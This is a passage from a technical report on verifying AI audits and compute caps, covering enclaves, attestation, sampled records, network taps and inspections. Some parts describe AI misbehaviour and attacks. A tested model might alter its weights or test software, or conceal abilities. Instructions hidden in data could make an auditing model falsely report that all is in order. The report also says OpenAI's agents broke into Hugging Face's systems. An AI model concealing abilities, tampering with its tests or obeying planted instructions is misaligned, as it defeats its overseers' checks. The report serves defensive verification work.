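| Two-party MPC for malicious parties | Only the evaluator | Nobody, though either side can stop the protocol |
| Enclave with an independent cloud operator | The operator and a chip maker together | The operator and a chip maker together |
| The 2026 tests | Google and a chip maker together, and possibly Google alone | Google and a chip maker together, and possibly Google alone |

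The table assumes that the developer enters the right model. An independent operator, such as Microsoft in the 2024 pilot, would have protected AVERI better but Google less well. On Google Cloud, Gemini's weights never left Google's infrastructure, whereas another operator could have tried to extract them from its machines. Independent hosting therefore shifts some of the risk from the evaluator to the developer, which may be one reason a developer would insist on using its own cloud.

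Enclaves can also fail because of ordinary software mistakes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of an enclave (or TEE, for trusted execution environment) system that summarises users' encrypted messages. Before the launch, the auditors found several flaws that compromised users' privacy, and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, then repaired them all. One lesson was that any input missing from the attestation can become a vulnerability. For example, if a settings file can switch on detailed logging and the enclave doesn't hash that file, the attestation looks the same whether logging is on or off.

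Even when an enclave has no flaws, its operator can learn something from how long it runs. Duddu and He warn that this time reveals the length of a language model's answer, because the model produces the answer one token at a time. Their system therefore pads every answer to a fixed length. Without padding, an operator that also owned the model could estimate how often the model refused to answer, since refusals tend to be short.

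Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help test highly advanced models. If such a model tried to alter its weights or the test software, they suggest, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But in the procedure they describe, the enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads, and they warn that an administrator with a remote login could change the code after the enclave had signed its report. To catch a model that did the same, the enclave would have to repeat the hashing during the test.

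### Which model AVERI tested

The attestation covers the software in the enclave but not the weights, which were Google's private input. The technical report describes no hash that ties the weights to the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that customers use. If the enclave worked as intended, AVERI knew that the responses came from the model Google had loaded, but it had only Google's word for which model that was. Loading a substitute would be a false input, which an enclave would process like any other input, as an MPC protocol would.

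Comparing the model's answers with those of the public service could expose a substitution, though the public service may add its own filters or instructions. If the evaluator used AILuminate's public practice prompts, similar answers would be weak evidence against a substitution, because Google could expect those prompts. The evaluator can't use its secret prompts without revealing them to the public service.

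Duddu and He describe a system in which an enclave hashes a model's weights after loading them and signs the hash. It then signs a record linking each answer to the question and the weights. They tested this with open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the developer had published a hash of the model it sells, the evaluator could compare it with the signed hash without seeing any weights.

This doesn't solve the problem, because the published hash is another statement by the developer. Customers would still need evidence that the service they use runs the model with that hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes providing it by running audits in enclaves and letting users verify that they are interacting with a model that passed. Its prototype uses Llama-3.1, whose weights are public. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly committed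 to a prototype with a similar purpose, which would sign a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a specific set of weights.

A developer that adopted such a system would have to give every new version a new hash. A hash changes completely if a single weight changes, so customers couldn't use it to tell a small correction from a different model. The developer and the auditor would need to agree on which updates require a new audit.

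AVERI also saw only the model's responses. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for evaluations inside enclaves, argues that tests limited to responses can't reliably detect some dangers, including abilities that a model conceals and hazardous knowledge that its developer failed to remove. The proposal would give evaluators measurements of the model's internal computations without the raw weights, and limit how much information leaves the enclave. It describes the hardware as ready for use, but nobody has yet built and tested the part that takes the measurements. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts enclaves, reports working in this direction with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, on tests that give auditors partial access to a model. Internal measurements would probably reveal more about the weights than responses do, so developers may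 bargain hard over which measurements the enclave releases.

### A language model as the go-between

In the pilots, the enclave ran the model under examination. *Auditor in a box*, a 2026 design, instead puts an openly available language model in the enclave to examine one side's private data and answer narrow questions about it. An auditor might ask, for instance, whether a developer trains its models on their own written reasoning. The answer could be spread across thousands of documents and programs, and such a question is hard to write as the kind of circuit that MPC needs.

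Both sides first sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the program code, the instructions to the language model and the permitted output. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a workshop paper on the same protocol, specifies that any change of scope requires new signatures from both sides. Both sides then encrypt their data so that only the enclave can decrypt it. In one worked example, a user submits her conversations with a chatbot, and the company behind it may ask only what share of the conversations concerned work. The company receives the totals but not the text of the conversations.

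The plan can limit the output to a single yes or no. A simple program enforces this limit, so it holds even if the language model malfunctions. But the limit applies to each run separately, so a weekly answer could still release up to 52 bits a year. With longer answers, the language model may reveal secrets. Duddu and He found that models in enclaves can disclose private inputs in response to cleverly phrased questions, so they trained their models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary.

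*Auditor in a box* assumes that each side may try to learn more than the plan allows, or to manipulate the language model, but that neither wants to be caught. In MPC terms, both are covert parties, but the paper doesn't state a probability of detection, so how well the design deters cheating is a matter of judgement. The assumption that a party wants to avoid being caught seems reasonable for a company that depends on its customers and regulators, but much less so for a rival state.

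The most obvious way to cheat is to hide instructions in the data, such as a sentence telling the language model to report that everything is in order. Because the model is public, a cheat can practise on its own copy until the trick works. The design has two defences:

- The plan names several language models, and the enclave picks one at random when the run starts. If there are five and a trick works on only one of them, it has a one-in-five chance of succeeding.
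- Each side adds a secret filter of its own to detect hidden instructions. The other side can't practise against a filter it has never seen. Since the filter is unreviewed code with access to private data, the enclave must let it read only and return very little.

A secret language model would be harder to practise against, but one side would have to supply it, and the other side couldn't rule out hidden behaviour in the model. For example, the model could raise a false alarm whenever the data mentioned a particular training method, which would reveal to its supplier that the developer was using that method. Taking a majority vote among five models from different auditing firms would reduce this risk, since a cheat would need to control three of them.

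The language model will also make mistakes. A developer that objects to a finding may submit slightly corrected data, or propose a further question whose answer would clear it. It might show, for instance, that what looked like the name of a public figure is an internal product name. A public log records every appeal, so others can see the rejections if a developer keeps editing its data until it passes. *Auditor in a box* argues that a developer has evidence to clear itself if and only if the finding was wrong. That is probably too optimistic, because an innocent developer may have no document that settles the matter, and a guilty one may be able to invent one.

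So far, the design exists only as a demonstration. It runs in a real enclave, but anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sets of data, and no hostile party has tried to break it.

Even in a finished version, each party would submit its own data and could tamper with them first. A developer could delete every record of a forbidden training run, and the enclave would then certify a truthful answer about the remaining records. It might be better to connect the language model directly to the developer's data centre and let it make many queries of its own. To hide the run, the developer would then have to falsify records consistently across many systems, which is harder than editing one file, but it would still control those systems.

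An enclave can show that a particular query ran as agreed, but only somebody with wide access can look for the same work going on elsewhere. *Auditor in a box* therefore proposes that an evaluator work inside the company, with access to its data and part of its code. The evaluator would decide which questions matter and connect the enclave to the systems that the company really uses, then return regularly to check that the connection was still in place and look for activity it didn't cover. Companies have already admitted outside testers on such terms. Rival states would be much less willing to do this, so treaty proposals turn to data centres whose equipment both sides have verified.

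## Checking inputs against hardware, records and inspections

Developer B used 30 units of training compute, but it can enter 10 in any of the protocols described so far. To catch the lie, the other developers need evidence about B's compute that B doesn't fully control. Several designs, most written with rival states in mind, would have B commit to detailed records of its work. A random sample of these records would then be checked against B's hardware, its network traffic and the computations themselves. Much of the necessary equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a serious attack.

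### Committing first and checking at random

Suppose B documents a year's work in 100,000 records, each stating what some of its chips were doing at a certain time. B publishes a hash of every record before anyone chooses which ones to check. It then reveals the chosen records, and a verifier acting for the other developers compares each with its hash and tests whether it is true.

If B knew the choice in advance, it could make those records accurate and falsify the rest. The verifier shouldn't control the choice either, since it might pick the records that contain the most valuable secrets. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, a system for checking outsourced training, calculate the choice from the commitments and a public random number that appears only after the commitments. (This is a different group from the one that built SCIF.)

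If a fraction f of the records is false, a single random check misses with probability 1 − f. The chance that k checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^k

For f = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only 0.1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and it takes 3,000 to reach 95%. The total number of records hardly matters, so a developer with ten million records needs no more checks than B does. Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, concludes that sampling becomes useful once a verifier can make hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period.

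Sampling makes it possible to deter false inputs with a penalty, which no protocol can do alone. If the chance of detection is 95%, a penalty of just over one nineteenth of the gain is enough, by the earlier formula for covert parties.

The calculation assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check works only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding something instead of 95%. The chance of detection also depends on how B divides its work into records. If B put a whole 20-unit training run into one record and understated it, only one record in 100,000 would be false, and 300 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Checking large records more often wouldn't help, because B would have recorded the run as small. The agreement should therefore fix the size of a record, for instance at one group of chips for one hour.

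### Work that B leaves out

Suppose B commits accurate records for 10 units of training and leaves out the other 20. Every check will succeed, because all the records on B's list are true. Even checking the entire list wouldn't reveal the missing training.

The verifier can avoid this problem by starting from B's chips instead of B's list. Suppose B's known chips can do 50 units of work in a year, and B used 30 for training, used 15 for answering customers, and left 5 idle. The agreement requires a record for every chip and every hour, including idle hours. If B leaves out the 20-unit run, 40% of the hours have no record, and everyone can see the gap. B can fill it only by claiming that the chips were idle or answering customers. Then 40% of its records are false, and ten random checks have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one false record.

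*Compute accounting*, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this method, aims to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The amount of training B could have hidden is at most the sum of

- the capacity for which B has no verified explanation,
- the capacity covered by false records that the checks missed, and
- the capacity of chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

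If B accounts for every hour and passes 300 checks, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the records are false. The second item is then at most 0.5 units, but random checks can't limit the third item.

B could also claim that a permitted job kept its chips busy for ten hours when it needed only five, and use the other five for secret training. Baker and colleagues therefore list two open problems: estimating how efficiently a given job could run on given chips, and estimating how much power it should draw. Power meters would also help expose supposedly idle chips that were drawing a lot of electricity.

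Cankaya describes another way to test whether a machine is idle. The verifier fills its memory with random data, leaving no room for a model, and then asks for randomly chosen pieces. A machine that had moved the data elsewhere would answer more slowly, because reading from its own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two. But nobody has yet shown that a verifier can reliably measure this difference over a data centre's network.

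### Finding all the chips

A chip registry lists each AI chip and its current owner. It would expose a developer that reported too few chips or secretly moved some to another site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) discusses identifying chips by secret keys built into them. If occasional visits are enough, inspectors could instead glue glitter to each chip and photograph the pattern.

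The registry's initial data must come from someone, so the verifier has to trust either the chip makers' production records or whoever monitors their factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make these chips, while many small data centres may be able to train a model together. After the first count, cameras could help confirm that the chips have not been moved.

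Chips sold before the registry existed are harder to find, and there are millions of them. The most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues. Any of these chips that are unregistered add to the third item in the calculation above, so the verifier also needs to estimate how many there are.

### Recording the traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. It can expose a developer that rewrites its history or describes a job falsely, because the hashes of the real traffic are already in the verifier's hands. In Cankaya's design, all traffic between a group of AI chips and the outside world passes through tapped cables:

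1. A glass splitter copies the light in the cable to a tap that the verifier supplied. The tap hashes the data and sends out only the hashes.
2. A second splitter gives B a copy of everything the tap sends. B calculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else.
3. B's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on as new light signals with different timing. This removes any information that the tap might have hidden in the colour or timing of the light.
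4. A third splitter returns a copy of the new signals to the verifier's equipment, which would notice if B had changed a hash.

B keeps the traffic itself. If the verifier later asks about some of the hashes, B must supply data that matches them, inside a closed test environment in its own building.

Each side has to trust its own processors, but not the other's. The only parts they both rely on are simple ones such as glass splitters, which either side can examine under a microscope. A shared chip would be much harder to examine. Researchers have hidden a backdoor in a chip by changing only the impurities that determine how its silicon conducts electricity, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

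B could still try to send data past the taps by radio or through power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such channels below a few thousand bits per second, but not to eliminate them. That may be enough to prevent large-scale secret training, because chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests exploiting this by giving groups of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but slow ones to the outside. Each group could then answer text questions efficiently but couldn't usefully join a larger training run.

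### Repeating some of the work

A tap outside a group of chips doesn't record the computation inside the group. To check that the traffic came from the claimed job, the verifier can rerun a randomly chosen piece of it. This exposes training disguised as serving customers, a different model from the declared one, or a false claim about how much computing the job needed.

Cankaya would use three separate sets of machines for this, one trusted by B, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data and do the same computation, and a result leaves the building only if all three sets produce it. B's machines can block a leak, and the verifier's can block a false pass, even if the other two sets are compromised. The fast chips that do most of the computation don't have to be trustworthy. A simple device compares their output with B's claimed result, which it hides from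 the chips so that they can't just copy it.

The verifier's machines could misuse their veto by disagreeing whenever some secret bit of B's data is 1. Each deliberate disagreement can leak one bit, so the two sides need to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate before investigating.

Even when nobody cheats, two machines can get different results from the same computation because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips add millions of numbers, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. Cankaya argues that the verifier can reproduce the result exactly if B records these details, including how many requests the chips processed together.

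Su and colleagues instead allow for small differences. In OVIG, the company doing the training saves the model at regular intervals and commits to the whole sequence. Each interval starts from the model the previous one ended with, so the company can't add undeclared training between them. A committee then repeats randomly chosen intervals and compares gradients, the numbers a training program uses to adjust the model. It accepts differences within limits measured on honest runs with ten types of chip.

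None of the attacks tested on OVIG succeeded. They included skipping some data, calculating less precisely and trying to steer particular answers. The checks added 14.3% to the computing required. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters. OVIG isn't designed to catch deviations that barely change the gradients, and it requires most of the committee to be honest. It also doesn't keep the training data secret from the committee, so a developer with a secret model would need to combine OVIG with something like the closed machines.

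False alarms are another problem. When Su and colleagues reused their limits with different data, settings or chips, they wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest intervals on average and 1.1% in the worst case. Over 300 checks, an honest developer would have about a 15% chance of failing at least once at the average rate and about a 96% chance at the worst rate. A single mismatch should therefore lead to more checks rather than an accusation. But if the parties excuse mismatches too readily, a dishonest developer can blame every one on a malfunction.

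Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the closed machines, because even slow proofs are practical when only a sample of answers needs them. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model. With an existing proof system, 100 of these chips could prove about 11,000 answers a day, or one in 1.6 million. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, each proof might take ten times as long.

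### Looking at the buildings

The other checks depend on physical inspection, because only somebody inside the building can find an untapped cable, an unregistered server or a tap that B has tampered with. Harack and colleagues propose a thorough first inspection, further visits when B replaces equipment, and some random visits. They expect data centres to be easier to open to inspectors than the missile sites that the United States and the Soviet Union inspected under their 1987 treaty, since a person walking past servers can't see the data inside.

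The verifier has to trust the inspectors to report what they find, and B has to trust them not to plant anything. Cankaya suggests that B could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other.

Inspectors can't see whether a chip's maker has altered its circuits. For the most advanced chips, nobody knows how to check this without destroying the chip, or how to prove that two chips are identical. Destroying a random sample helps if a cheat needs to alter many chips. If one altered chip among 100,000 is enough to steal data or falsify records, inspectors who destroy 300 have only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

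### Whom each proposal expects to cheat

The main proposals combine these mechanisms differently, partly because they assume different adversaries. Brundage and colleagues are mainly concerned with companies, so the table lists their two highest assurance levels next to three treaty designs.

| Proposal | Assumed adversary | Main evidence | Collusion that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | States, including their armed forces and intelligence agencies | Commitments made by chips or network equipment, with the data opened in a neutral data centre | Between one side and the neutral operator, host country or chip maker |
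| Baker and colleagues | States determined to hide violations | Six layers: chip security features, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Among suppliers, or among staff who all keep the secret |
| Cankaya | A government and all its companies, acting together but afraid of being caught | Taps, repeated work and guarded buildings | Between one side and the other's guards, inspectors or equipment suppliers |
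| Brundage and colleagues, third level | A company that may deceive its auditors | Full access and continuous monitoring over several years | Between the company and all its auditors, or with hardware suppliers |
| Brundage and colleagues, fourth level | A company or state with great resources and a strong motive to cheat | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections and destructive tests of chips | Among teams that are less independent than they seem |

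The six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose are meant to be largely independent. If each had a 30% chance of missing a violation and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it less than 0.1% of the time. But three layers depend on people, and a state that could intimidate its AI workforce might weaken all three at once.

Harack and colleagues propose using several data centres in different countries to reduce dependence on one neutral operator. They regard whether such data centres are feasible as a crux, since nobody has publicly shown how to secure one against the most capable states. Enclaves could serve as a starting point. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that they are probably good enough for commercial models, but not for secrets that a great power is trying hard to steal.

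Auditors can't detect undisclosed training runs at the lower two of Brundage and colleagues' levels, so the best audits now in use would probably not detect B's missing 20 units. The third level could reveal a large run if the compute accounting were good enough. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be ready by early 2027 at the soonest, and the fourth by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

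The most important difference for a secure sum is who counts as a separate party. Eight American developers are eight parties if the worry is that companies will deceive each other, but under Cankaya's assumptions they and their government are a single party. A protocol that withstands six colluding developers therefore gives another country no assurance that their figures are true. Cankaya also argues that totals alone can't rule out secret AI development, because they don't show what the chips were used for. Verifiers would still need the detailed records even if a secure sum added up the evidence for a compute cap.

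### Adding up checked figures

The developers could connect a secure sum to checked records in four steps:

1. Every record includes a separate commitment to the amount of training it covers. For this they use a type of commitment that anyone can add up without opening, so that commitments to 12 and 18 combine into a commitment to 30.
2. The verifier's random checks confirm these amounts along with the rest of the record.
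3. Anyone can combine all of B's commitments into a single commitment to its total, 30.
4. The developers run a secure sum and comparison designed for malicious parties, and each proves that its input matches its combined commitment. They learn only whether the group is over or under the cap.

If B now enters 10, its proof fails. B could have lowered its input only by falsifying its records before anyone chose which ones to check. Each record also needs a range proof. Otherwise B could cancel its 20-unit run with one negative entry, which the random checks would almost certainly miss.

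Checks can miss small errors. If four developers each have 50 units of capacity and falsely label 1% of it, they hide 2 units in total. Each developer has only a 5% chance of passing 300 checks, but a group that wanted to allow for this could set the threshold at 58 units instead of 60.

If every developer trusted the same inspector, they could give it their figures to add up. This would take less work and produce an equally accurate verdict. The secure sum is useful because nobody has to hold all the figures, so no single leak or bribe can reveal them all.

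That advantage disappears if the checks reveal the figures. About 60% of B's records concern training. An inspector who read 300 randomly chosen records from B could estimate its training compute at between 27 and 33 units without seeing the total. If the same person inspected every developer, a secure sum would hide very little from them. The developers would need closed machines that report only whether the records are correct, or a different inspector for each developer.

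Using a different inspector for each developer protects secrecy but makes a false verdict more likely. Suppose each inspector has a 5% chance of being corrupt. A single inspector for all developers then has a 5% chance of making the verdict worthless. With eight inspectors, one per developer, there is a 34% chance that at least one is corrupt, and one large false figure may be enough to change the verdict from "over" to "under". With two independent inspectors per developer, the chance that both are corrupt for at least one developer falls to about 2%. Given the results of the Gujarat experiment, letting developers choose or pay their inspectors would be unwise.

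An honest inspector also needs enough access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An inspector working under these terms couldn't draw a random sample of B's records and would have to rely on whatever B chose to show.

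Two rival states may never agree on one inspector, so a joint computation is more useful to them than to companies in the same country. Each state could check the other's records by running its own machines inside the other's closed environment. The two could then use a two-party protocol to check whether their combined compute exceeds the cap. The protocol would have to keep the total hidden and reveal only the verdict, because either state could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.
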